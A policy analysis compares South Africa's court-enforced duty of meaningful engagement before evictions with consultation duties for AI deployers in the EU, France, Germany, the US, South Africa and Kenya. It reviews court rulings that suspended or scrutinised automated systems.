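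The judges ordered the municipality to engage with the occupiers and to seek them out itself. They suggested putting notices on the shacks, setting up notice boards, handing out pamphlets in English and two other local languages, and leaving people enough time to attend. If the municipality applied for another eviction, a court would consider whether it had complied. The municipality did not oppose the appeal.

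Occupiers also need to know what is available. In *Ryckloff-Beleggings (Edms) Beperk v Occupiers of Erf 791 of the Farm Randjesfontein* (2022), the Gauteng High Court ordered Johannesburg to give the occupiers a list of its properties. The occupiers made their living from recycling and needed land where they could continue, but they could hardly propose a site without knowing what the City owned.

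These cases fit a wider pattern. In a doctoral thesis, *Giving Effect to the Right to Participatory Democracy*, Power (2021) reviewed judgments about legislatures, evictions and local government. She found failures of process and implementation at every level, and concluded that people under-used the channels that did exist.

From 2014, experts and officials in Johannesburg drew up an Inner-City Housing Implementation Plan, which set out how to provide emergency accommodation and relocate people facing eviction. But SERI's researchers understood that the City would consult on the relocation process only after approving it. The plan provided for about 9,500 homes and was meant to run from 2017 to 2022. The mayor approved it, but officials never put it to the council, and the City carried out only parts of it.

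On 31 August 2023 a fire killed at least 76 people in the Usindiso building, which the City owned. Gauteng province appointed a commission of inquiry under Sisi Khampepe, a retired Constitutional Court judge who had heard the Schubart Park case. In May 2024 she found that the City and its property company had known about the "appalling conditions" for years and done nothing, Fin24 (2024) reported. SABC News' *Inquiry finds City of Joburg liable for Usindiso fire deaths* (2024) reported that the City had never attended to repairs and had broken its own by-laws.

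For its second report, the Khampepe Commission inspected 110 inner-city properties. Only five had allegations that people other than the owners were collecting rent, although politicians often describe such buildings as "hijacked" by criminals. At least 67 had no basic services (77% of the buildings it counted, according to the commission), and 62 had no fire safety equipment.

The last figure is the clearest evidence that Olivia Road did not change the City's general practice. The City had agreed to put fire extinguishers in the San Jose building within weeks, which was the cheapest part of the agreement and required no new housing. Seventeen years later, most of the buildings the commission counted still had none.

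The duty to house people had a more mixed effect. The commission found that evictions had come to a standstill because the City could not provide enough emergency accommodation, leaving residents trapped in dangerous buildings. Critics could reasonably say the judges helped cause this harm. But without the duty, many of the same people would have been on the street. Lack of money was also not the whole problem, since the City had returned a national emergency housing grant unspent at the end of a financial year.

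There was little sign of change after the fire. In August 2024, after another fire killed four people, the chair of Parliament's housing committee complained that he saw no "tangible action" on Khampepe's first report, according to Parliament of South Africa (2024). Panyaza Lesufi, the premier of Gauteng, released the second report on 3 September 2025. TimesLIVE's *Usindiso inquiry finds policy failures, pricey homes push poor into unsafe buildings* (2025) quoted him as blaming extreme poverty and a severe lack of affordable housing.

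Within a week, the South African Human Rights Commission condemned Lesufi for saying that evictions would take place in the middle of the night. *SAHRC slams Lesufi's plan for night-time evictions* (Ntanzi, 2025) reported the Commission's view that municipalities and private security companies often carried out evictions without court orders. People evicted this way never get a hearing, so a duty that judges enforce at eviction hearings does not protect them.

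### Who speaks for the residents

The commission found that occupiers' committees were the one thing that helped. Officials cooperated more with occupiers who had formed one, as at Fraser House, the only emergency building still in good condition. Committees collected money for cleaning and took residents' problems to the City, and their buildings seemed to deteriorate less. Committees may form more easily in buildings that are already in better shape, so the commission's evidence doesn't prove that they kept the buildings in better condition.

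Slovo Park, an informal settlement of about 3,700 households in Johannesburg (unrelated to Joe Slovo in Cape Town), offers better evidence because its residents were organised long before the improvement came. The settlement dates from the early 1990s, and SERI's first study of it, published in 2014 in the *Community Practice Notes* series on residents' organisations, was titled *Twenty Years of Broken Promises*. The community forum then went to the High Court, which ordered the City to upgrade the settlement on site. A task team that included the forum and government officials followed up the order and got electricity installed, and SERI titled the study's second edition *Some Gains At Last*.

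The forum had been organised throughout the twenty years of unkept promises. The court order was the new factor, and the forum was there to follow it up. This supports Ray's view that lasting, organised groups get more from officials when they can credibly threaten to sue. However, SERI litigates on behalf of such groups, so it is not a neutral observer.

### Where engagement worked

All of these cases reached a court, so they are not typical. When a city and its residents agree on a move through talks, there is usually no judgment, so the record leaves out these successes. It also leaves out people who left without resisting because they had no lawyer. SERI has studied ordinary eviction cases in the Johannesburg Central Magistrate's Court, according to its *Research Reports* page. Those cases are a better guide to everyday practice than the Constitutional Court's.

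The five cases below are still useful for comparison. Residents had lawyers in all of them, so legal help alone cannot explain why the results differ.

| Case | Were residents still living there when the court ruled? | What the court fixed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olivia Road | Yes | A date for reporting on the talks | Moved to temporary rooms in 2008 |
| Joe Slovo | Yes | Size of units, share of new homes, timetable | Eviction abandoned by 2011 |
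| Saratoga Avenue | Yes | Who must get a room, and by when | Moved to temporary rooms |
| Slovo Park | Yes | Upgrade on site | Electricity installed |
| Schubart Park | No | A right to return, without a date | Still not back in September 2025 |

Whether residents still occupied their homes seems to matter most. In the first four cases, the authority or owner wanted something that was difficult to get while the residents were there, or the residents could stay while they argued. The Schubart Park residents had a stronger legal right than the Olivia Road occupiers and a more detailed engagement order, but they were already out of their homes.

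It also helped if a court had decided the main question before the talks, precisely enough that anyone could tell if its order was not followed. The Saratoga Avenue occupiers got rooms because the Court had named them and set a date, though talks might have given them better ones. Slovo Park combined a ruling with talks. A judge decided that the settlement would stay, and the task team worked out the layout and the electricity.

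Officials also need something to offer. Johannesburg was already converting buildings when it began talks with the Olivia Road occupiers, whereas Tshwane depended on a developer whose contract a new city government then disputed. A change of government can also help residents, as the one in 2009 probably did at Joe Slovo.

An organised community seems necessary but not enough. Schubart Park's residents have had a committee throughout. It agreed to the mediation panel in 2012, and in 2025 its chairperson was still asking the City to carry out the Court's ruling.

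## Which laws already require AI deployers to consult the people affected?

South African judges developed the duty to engage through a series of eviction cases, whereas the duties that apply to AI come mostly from legislators and government offices and vary widely from place to place. Depending on the country, a city that buys software to flag possible benefit fraud may have to write an assessment of the software's effects, negotiate with its own staff or hold a public hearing. Claimants seldom have a right to be heard before the city starts using the software.

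### The European Union: an assessment without a hearing

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk systems, a class that includes systems used in hiring, credit, welfare benefits and policing. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants does not normally have to do the assessment.

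*Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the deployer to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm those groups risk. The deployer must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

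The article does not require the deployer to talk to anyone in the groups it has listed. In Olivia Road, Yacoob also wanted the City to establish the consequences of an eviction, but he expected officials to find out from the occupiers. The city with the fraud software could complete its assessment without meeting a claimant, but it would then probably miss things only claimants know, such as how long a family can manage after a payment is wrongly stopped.

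The Act's preamble states that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not impose duties of its own.

Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, write that deployers should involve equality bodies, consumer agencies and data protection authorities, and give them six weeks to respond. The enacted Article 27 contains no such period. Their description resembles an amendment that the European Parliament adopted in 2023, which would also have had deployers involve representatives of the people likely to be affected, as far as possible. Negotiators dropped the amendment from the final law.

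Enforcement is weak too. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, for breaking certain duties. These include deployers' general duties under Article 26 but not the duty to carry out an assessment under Article 27, so each member state decides the penalty for skipping one.

Anyone can complain to the regulator about a breach. The Act does not give affected people a specific right to sue over a missing or careless assessment. Approved consumer organisations may be able to bring a collective case, which could help people a bank has scored, but benefit claimants may not count as consumers.

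The Act gives individuals more rights after a decision has gone against them. The law firm Taylor Wessing summarises Article 86 as requiring a deployer, on request, to explain the main elements of a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the AI's role in it. A claimant could use the explanation to contest a stopped payment, but it comes too late to influence whether the city uses the software or how the city sets it up.

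### Notice to workers, and a postponement

Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at work. It does not require employers to ask for the workers' views, though national labour law may.

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 8 July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law that delayed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for most uses that directly affect people's rights, including hiring, credit and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

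The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for changing the timetable. The technical standards that developers need were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. Those are fair reasons to give developers more time but much weaker reasons to delay Article 26(7), since an employer does not need a technical standard to tell its staff that software will rate them.

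If a deployer's system was on the market before the new date, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, but private companies have no such deadline. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may never have to assess it under Article 27. The O'Regan and Ponnan judgments gave weight to what had already happened, and this rule similarly benefits deployers who act before the duty applies.

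The amending law also simplified the assessment. A deployer can now copy in parts of an assessment it has already made under data protection law, and the EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire with an automated tool. This reduces duplication, but an automated form also makes it easier to complete an assessment without speaking to the people affected. The AI Office will decide whether the questionnaire includes a question about consulting them.

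### Data protection law: "where appropriate"

Before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires it to assess that use and ask the people concerned for their views. This covers software that evaluates people extensively and automatically and leads to decisions with legal effects on them, so it applies to many high-stakes AI deployments. The duty rests on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, which is usually the deployer.

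Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires the controller to seek the views of data subjects (the people whose data it uses) or their representatives, but only "where appropriate" and without prejudice to commercial or public interests or to security. A city could argue that consulting claimants would help fraudsters, and a company could argue that consultation would reveal its plans to competitors.

In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities issued guidance that narrows this discretion a little. A controller can seek views through a survey, for example, or by putting questions to staff representatives. It should record its reasons if it decides not to seek views or goes against the views it receives.

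That is close to a duty to respond, except that the controller only has to keep the response on file. The GDPR does not require controllers to publish their assessments, so people outside the organisation usually cannot tell whether it consulted anyone, and researchers cannot easily count how often consultation happens. Under the Olivia Road rule, by contrast, a municipality has to give a judge its account of the engagement, and the occupiers can contradict it.

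Data subjects can complain to a regulator, which can fine a controller up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for breaching Article 35. They can also go to court if they think unlawful processing has infringed their rights. To win on Article 35(9) alone, they would have to show that consultation was "appropriate" and that failing to consult infringed a right of their own, and a controller could readily dispute both.

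### Employees in France and Germany

Employees in both countries have had stronger rights than any of these since long before the AI Act, and they exercise those rights through elected representatives.

In France, a company with at least 50 employees must consult its social and economic committee before it introduces new technology. The employer must give the committee precise written information and a reasoned reply to its observations. The committee can appoint an expert, and the employer pays most of the cost. The committee normally has one month to give an opinion, or two if it appoints an expert, and if it misses the deadline the law treats its opinion as negative. Once the consultation is over, the employer can go ahead even if the committee advised against it. If the employer doesn't consult the committee, the committee can ask a judge to suspend the project until it does.

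The French rules therefore require most of what Chenwi and Tissington's guide recommends for communities, such as early information, expert help and a serious answer, but they don't require the employer to change anything.

Since 2021, Germany's Works Constitution Act has expressly required employers to inform the works council, the elected body that represents employees, in good time when they plan to use AI in work processes, and to discuss the effects with it. When the council has to assess an AI system, the law presumes that it needs an outside expert. The employer also needs the council's agreement to use technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. Courts have applied this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer's purpose, so it covers a lot of workplace software.

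If the employer and the works council can't agree, either can take the matter to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement. The works council can also ask a labour court to stop an employer who goes ahead without it.

Judges and commentators worried that refusing the eviction in Joe Slovo would have given residents a veto at other people's expense. When a German works council refuses a system, a conciliation board weighs both sides and decides, so the council can't block a useful system indefinitely. This also gives the employer a reason to make a decent offer early.

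These rights depend on conditions that few other affected groups share. Employees know who belongs to their group, work for one organisation, and already have elected representatives, whom the employer must pay for time spent in that role. The law also gives these rights only to employees. If a bank buys AI that scores customers' phone calls, the customers have no say, although the bank's employees do because the software also rates their work.

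### The United States: from "affected communities" to "end users"

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued a memorandum on the government's own use of AI that came close to creating a general duty to consult. If an agency used AI in a way that affected people's rights, for example in deciding benefits, it had to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, in the design, development and use of the system, and let their feedback inform its decisions. Where consulting the individuals was impractical, as in a fraud investigation, the memorandum suggested consulting a representative group instead. That is a sensible answer to the objection that a city can't discuss fraud software with the people it may investigate.

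Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system, unless they got an extension or a waiver. The government's first consolidated inventory that December listed about 230 uses that affected rights or safety, and the budget office had extended the deadline for about 200 of them.

The new administration replaced the memorandum on 3 April 2025, before most of those extensions had run out. The replacement still requires agencies to assess "high-impact" AI in advance, and gave them a year to implement this and other safeguards. Its consultation section now refers to end users and the public, and no longer specifically requires agencies to consult affected communities.

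The change matters because an end user is often not the person at risk. When an agency uses software to flag benefit claims, its end users are the caseworkers who read the flags. Their views are useful because they will notice if the flags are often wrong, but they do not lose their income when that happens. "The public" includes claimants, but an agency can satisfy that part with a general request for comments, which few claimants are likely to see. The Makhanda judges found the same flaw in the notices about the Wild Coast.

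A budget office memorandum contains instructions for agencies, and ordinarily nobody outside the government can sue over a breach. A new administration can also withdraw it without a vote in Congress. The South African duty has survived several changes of government, mainly because the Constitutional Court based it on the Constitution.

### Hearings and votes on police technology

Some American cities and counties, unlike the federal government, require consultation before surveillance technology can be used. Santa Clara County in California adopted an early ordinance of this kind in 2016. That year the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, began promoting a model version called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. More than twenty cities and counties have since passed their own ordinances.

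The procedure varies but typically has three stages. The police department writes a report on what the technology does, what it costs and how it could harm people, along with a policy on how officers may use it. The public can then comment at a hearing. Finally, the elected council votes, and the department may not acquire or use the technology without its approval. In Oakland, a commission of residents reviews the proposal before it reaches the council, the department must report every year on how it has used the technology, and anyone can sue to stop a violation.

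These ordinances are unusual because a council votes on the system in public and can still reject it. Under the other laws, the organisation that wants the system usually decides how to respond to the comments. But a council answers to all its voters, and the people whom police watch most closely may be a small minority of them. The ordinances don't require anyone to seek those people out, as the Constitutional Court required the municipality to do in *Ngomane*.

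*Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft, 2019) found that reviews under Seattle's ordinance gave the public little information about machine learning, even where the technology depended on it. Residents could learn from such a review that the police wanted a camera system without learning that software would identify vehicles or people in the footage, so they couldn't usefully comment on the software's errors or bias.

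The officials whom the ordinances constrain can also weaken them, and so can voters. San Diego adopted an ordinance in 2022, discovered that it covered hundreds of technologies already in use, gave departments more time and later narrowed its scope. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters let the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval. After a year of use, the department will have trained its officers and can point to arrests, so the city's supervisors are less likely to refuse. Kollapen's point about sequence applies here, although the supervisors can still withhold approval.

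### South Africa's own AI policy

South Africa has no AI statute. The nearest duty in force is section 71 of its data protection law, the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013, which restricts significant decisions about a person based solely on automated profiling. A company that relies on the Act's exception for contracts may have to let the person make representations about the decision and explain the logic behind it. Section 71 doesn't require the company to consult the people a system affects about whether to adopt it.

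South Africa's drafting of a national AI policy led to a dispute about public participation. The cabinet approved a draft on 25 March 2026, and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published it on 10 April with 60 days for comment. The *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) proposed an AI ombudsperson and an AI Ethics Board. Officials called the draft a "work-in-progress" that would need extensive outside consultation.

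The officials gave two accounts of their consultation so far. According to the explanatory note, they based the draft on a 2024 framework, the 32 submissions they received on it, and talks within government. A later section mentions consultations with academia, industry, civil society and "grassroots movements", but it doesn't name any of the groups or describe what they said, so readers can't check what the groups asked for or whether the officials changed anything as a result. Both accounts may be true, if the wider talks came before the framework.

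People could comment by post or email on an 86-page document that the department posted on two government websites. Mbenenge had found a similar method inadequate for a Wild Coast community with little internet access. The department can't hold a meeting in every village for a national policy, but AI systems that decide on grants or loans will affect many of the same people.

Article One, an organisation that promotes participatory government, asked the minister, Solly Malatsi, to extend the deadline. Its director, McCrindle, writes in *AI Policy Debacle Shows Dangers of Technology Used Without Public Oversight* that one reason for the request was the constitutional requirement of meaningful public participation. The minister's office replied that it could not commit to an extension. By then McCrindle had found six sources in the reference list that seemed not to exist, and he wrote back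 to say so. He also asked for the 32 submissions, including those from Microsoft and Huawei, so that people could judge how far companies had influenced the draft.

News24 had also found that several of the journals cited were fictitious. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The cabinet approved the withdrawal on 5 June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). ITWeb reported that the formal notice was dated 12 June, two days after the comment period would have closed.

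The invented references were embarrassing, and they also made it harder for the public to participate. People who comment on a policy rely on the evidence it presents, and those who read this one in the first two weeks could not tell which parts rested on real research. The Makhanda judges had treated information as part of consultation. McCrindle made the same connection when he argued that the public now needed extra time to check every source.

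In May the department told Parliament's communications committee that staff had used ChatGPT to edit the document. It had suspended two officials and appointed a panel of unpaid experts. ITWeb reported that MPs asked why the minister had chosen six people instead of holding a colloquium with many groups. Malatsi replied that the department would still engage with outsiders. According to another ITWeb report, the panel advises the minister, while the department redrafts the document.

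The choice of experts fits the problem Malatsi had identified, the quality of the document. It does less for people who thought too few people had been consulted on the first draft, since they must again wait for officials to finish before they can respond. The department had aimed to invite public comment in January 2027. By late October, the draft was due to go to cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*.

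TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported on 24 November that officials had told a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft of the AI policy. The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

The public would have a firmer right to take part in making an Act than in making a policy. Under *Doctors for Life*, the Constitutional Court can strike down a statute if Parliament did not reasonably involve the public in making it. That rule governs law-making, so it would not directly cover a cabinet policy.

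### How the duties compare with meaningful engagement

The table compares each duty with what the Constitutional Court requires before an eviction. It leaves out South Africa's AI policy because no text has been adopted.

| Duty | Whom must the deployer hear? | When? | Does it owe them an answer? | Who can go to court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful engagement before eviction, South Africa | People who may become homeless, individually and collectively | Normally before litigation | Yes, a reasonable response | Occupiers, and a judge must check before ordering eviction |
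| EU AI Act, Article 27, from December 2027 | Nobody | Assessment before first use | No | No specific right for affected people |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(7), from December 2027 | Nobody, but workers get notice | Before use | No | Depends on national law |
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Data subjects or their representatives, where appropriate | Before processing | No, though guidance asks for reasons on file | Data subjects, if they can show an infringed right |
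| French committee | Elected staff representatives | Before the decision | Yes, with reasons | The committee |
| German works council | Elected staff representatives | While planning | Yes, and monitoring technology needs their agreement | The works council |
| US federal memorandum, 2025 | End users and the public, when appropriate | During design and use | No, but feedback should inform decisions | Ordinarily nobody outside government |
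| US city surveillance ordinances | Anyone who comments | Before purchase or use | No, but the council votes in public | Residents, in cities such as Oakland |
| South African data protection law, section 71 | The person facing an automated decision | Around that decision | An explanation of the logic | That person |

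## Have courts stopped automated systems over consultation or fair process?

Courts have enforced some of these duties against automated systems, most often in France. Judges there have ordered employers to suspend AI tools, mostly office software, until they consult employees' elected representatives. When a system threatened people's income or privacy, judges usually relied on other duties.

### French employers who started too early

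In January 2024 a company told its social and economic committee, the French form of works council, that it planned to introduce new AI applications. The committee asked several times for a consultation, but the company thought it only had to inform the committee. The committee sued in June, and the company began a consultation in September. By November the committee was back in court, complaining that the company had put the applications into use without waiting for its opinion.

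The company replied that it was still testing the applications. The Nanterre court rejected this argument on 14 February 2025, according to the law firm CMS in *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*. The judge treated the pilot as a first rollout and suspended the applications until the consultation ended. Employees had been using some of them for several months, according to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, reports that the court also fined the company.

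San Francisco lets its police use a tool for a year before they submit a policy for it. A long pilot would likewise give an employer reasons to keep a tool before anyone had given an opinion on it.

Infopro Digital, a publisher of trade magazines, had given journalists and other staff generative AI tools, and its managers argued that generative AI was not a new technology. In July 2025, a court in Créteil ordered the company to disable all the tools until it had consulted the committees at two subsidiaries. SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, a statement by staff representatives, reports that the court set a penalty of €1,000 for each day of breach and awarded each committee €5,000 in damages. CMS's *L’IA suspendue* describes this as the first French ruling to expressly treat AI as a new technology.

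SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025) gives the representatives' account of what happened next. At the end of August, management disabled only two tools, ChatGPT and Digi. The consultation began a month later. Experts appointed by the committees spent two months on it and concluded that staff lacked information and training, and that managers had no idea how AI would affect their jobs. Both committees gave negative opinions. Management promised a training plan but refused to adopt a charter or to consult regularly during the project. It had re-enabled both tools by early December.

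The representatives were a party to the dispute, and management might describe its concessions more generously. By the representatives' account, the court order covered every generative AI tool in the company but took only two out of use, for a little over three months. The staff gained some training and two expert reports they could use in later negotiations.

In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal also ruled for a committee, suspending AI tools at a specialist media company until the company completed the consultation. The company may be Infopro Digital. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) explains that a technology is new if it is new to the company, even if others in the industry already use it. It also did not matter that some employees had been using AI on their own initiative.

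### When a new version is not new

The committee at the public broadcaster France Télévisions challenged two tools and won on one. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, in its *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), suspended the rollout of MedIAGen, a platform through which staff could use generative AI and build their own assistants. About 800 people had used it since 2024, and the company wanted to offer it to everyone. The judge held that it was enough that the new technology could affect workers, and that the committee did not have to show that a project was large or prove a particular harm. She set a penalty of €1,500 a day for up to six months.

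The other tool, Raiponse, was a chatbot that answered employees' questions about personnel matters. The committee had given its opinion on the first version in 2022. In March 2025 the company launched a second version based on a large language model. Minutes of a committee meeting recorded a concern that it might misinterpret the rules and lead employees to give up rights. The judge replied that the old version had also got about 15% of its answers wrong, so the risk was not new, and she found no added function likely to affect workers.

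This half of the ruling is less convincing. Two chatbots can make mistakes equally often but in different ways, and an employee may find it harder to spot a mistake in a fluent, detailed answer. Developers also replace their models frequently. If a new model does not count as a new technology, a committee may be consulted only once, on a version that the company then replaces. France Télévisions also argued that it could not return to the first version because the supplier had stopped supporting it in February 2025. The judge did not need to rule on that argument, but deployers who depend on outside suppliers will often be able to make it.

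The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) ordered a consultation at CS Group, an IT company with 2,241 employees, and suspended a software rollout until it had taken place. The company wanted to replace software that recorded employees' skills and produced their CVs. The old software already used AI, and the court accepted that the two replacements did not do much more. It ordered the consultation because of how the new tools would be used. Only two business units had used the old software, while everyone would use the new tools, and managers would also draw on the data in annual appraisals and when choosing people for assignments.

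The lawsuit had already led the company to pause the rollout while it waited for the ruling. This pause probably mattered more than the penalty, which was €500 a day for at most 90 days on each of the two orders. A large employer could easily have paid the maximum of €90,000.

### A pilot that was allowed

Employers have also won. On 10 February 2026, at an employer's request, the Paris court cancelled the committee's decision to appoint an expert to study a trial of Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* gives the court's two reasons. The trial was to last four months, with volunteers only, and the employer had not yet decided to go further. The court also found the committee's fears about lost jobs and heavier workloads hypothetical, since the assistant was not meant for any particular task or post.

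CMS approves of the ruling but accepts that a committee could insist on consultation if a trial lasted until the employer had in effect made its decision. The ruling can therefore be reconciled with the Nanterre one. In both cases the employer called the project a test, but an employer can still easily drop a tool at the end of a short trial with volunteers.

According to CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA*, judges have generally been fairly favourable to committees that ask for a consultation, but more cautious about the committees' right to appoint experts. That caution could weaken the duty to consult, because a committee without an expert has to rely mainly on what the employer and the supplier tell it about the software.

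### A grant that people could claim only online

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults of working age who have almost no income. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. From April 2022 people could apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then checked their names against government databases and asked their banks how much money had come into their accounts. Anyone who had received more than the income limit, R624 a month by August 2022, could lose the grant.

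The bank check mostly compares two numbers, so few people would call it AI. But it is the closest South African case to a high-stakes AI deployment, because the software screens millions of people and its errors cost people income.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules, represented by SERI's lawyers. In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa ruled for them in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The government had argued that anyone could apply quickly on a smartphone, and that people in rural areas could borrow one from a relative or their chief. Twala rejected this because many of the poorest people had no phone or internet access, and applicants for other grants could get help in person at SASSA's offices (paragraphs 95 to 98).

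He found that both checks were unreliable. The databases listed people as employed or studying long after they had stopped, and the applicants cited researchers who estimated that this led to a false rejection rate of 35%. The bank check counted any deposit as income, including loans and money held for a relative. SASSA itself had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its reports (paragraph 132).

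Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. In *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (The Conversation, 2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the drop to the new digital process. But the same regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the digital process is only part of the explanation.

Twala struck down both checks and gave people the right to apply at SASSA's offices. He ruled that only regular payments count as income and that people may submit new evidence on appeal. He also gave the government four months to produce plans for raising the grant and for paying the 10% to 15% of approved applicants each month who never received their money.

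The judge based his ruling on the rights to equality and social security (sections 9 and 27 of the Constitution) and on the unreasonableness of the rules, not on a lack of engagement. The applicants did not ask him to find that the government should have consulted people before designing the system, and he made no such finding. The closest he came to the subject was quoting a passage from O'Regan's judgment in the Phiri water case, which requires a government to disclose its research and the alternatives it considered when someone challenges a social policy in court.

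Twala cited *Albutt*, a 2010 case, for its general test of whether a decision is rational. *Albutt* could also have supported an argument about engagement, because the Constitutional Court held that the president could not rationally consider pardons for politically motivated crimes without hearing the victims. A future applicant could argue that a government cannot rationally design a grant system without hearing the people who depend on it. The beneficiaries' affidavits support this argument, since they described errors that officials did not dispute.

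However, Twala also found that the government used these barriers to cut the number of recipients and save money. The National Treasury denied this and said the checks were meant to stop fraud and waste. If Twala was right, officials already knew that the checks excluded people who qualified, and meeting claimants would have told them little.

Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025, as allAfrica reported. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order, and the system changed little. When the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, applications were still online and SASSA still checked bank accounts every month, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The government had added self-help kiosks at SASSA offices, help by email and community outreach.

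Treasury's lawyer told the judges that the changes the applicants wanted could cost up to R139 billion a year. SASSA's lawyer said that replacing automated processing with human decisions for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". Jason Brickhill, the applicants' lawyer, answered that the order only gave another way to apply to new applicants who could not use the online form. He added that a government that wants to spend less should change the eligibility rules openly instead of relying on faulty databases. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at an office.

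The cost figure is mainly an argument against the order to raise the grant and the income limit. It is a weaker argument on the databases, because correcting a wrong record costs money only by giving someone a grant that the rules already allow.

The court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that about 8 million people were receiving the grant, which the government had extended until March 2028. The Department of Social Development had written a replacement policy that was ready to go to cabinet and then to public consultation, but Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment. The lawsuit has therefore delayed claimants' chance to comment on the next system, while the one that Twala declared unlawful continues.

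### A duty to find out: Bridges

South Wales Police used live facial recognition to scan crowds and compare faces with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued after the cameras covered him twice, once in a shopping street and once at a protest. The Court of Appeal ruled for him in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* in August 2020.

The judges found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. They also found that the force had wrongly assumed in its data protection impact assessment that it was not infringing anyone's right to privacy. Finally, they found that it had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups.

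The force had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not disclose the system's training data. The judges understood why a company might want to keep the data confidential, but held that this did not excuse the police, who could not delegate the duty.

The equality duty requires a public body to make inquiries, which can include asking the people affected, but it does not require consultation. In this case a technical test was more useful, because people in a crowd cannot tell how often software misidentifies people like them.

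The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully but did not ban the technology. The force stopped using it, then returned to it under new national guidance. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory published tests of the software. It found no significant difference in errors by race or sex at the match threshold the police had adopted, but more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds. These results gave the force evidence about which threshold to use.

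Canada's Supreme Court had taken a similar approach in *Ewert v Canada* (2018). The prison service had scored Indigenous prisoners with psychological and risk-assessment tools for years, despite doubts about whether the tools were accurate for them. The court declared that the service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep accurate information, but did not order it to stop using the tools.

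### Kenya's missing assessments

Kenyan judges have gone further. In October 2021 the High Court set aside the government's decision to issue cards for Huduma Namba, a national digital identity scheme with data on more than 30 million people. The government had not carried out the impact assessment that the Data Protection Act of 2019 requires, and the judge ordered it to do one before continuing. The government argued that it had collected the data before the Act came into force, but the judge applied the Act anyway because the Constitution already protected privacy.

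A new government dropped the scheme after the 2022 election and started another, Maisha Namba. The High Court paused that one too over a missing assessment, according to the University of Copenhagen's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. The first ruling had apparently not led officials to do the assessment early. The court later lifted the suspension, and the government resumed issuing cards in 2024.

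The Worldcoin case involved a private company, Tools for Humanity, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. The company scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to prove that they are human. Kenyans who signed up received cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings, and more than 350,000 registered within a week of the launch, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*. In August 2023, after the data protection regulator complained, a judge stopped the company from processing new biometric data until the court had heard the case, as JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023) reported.

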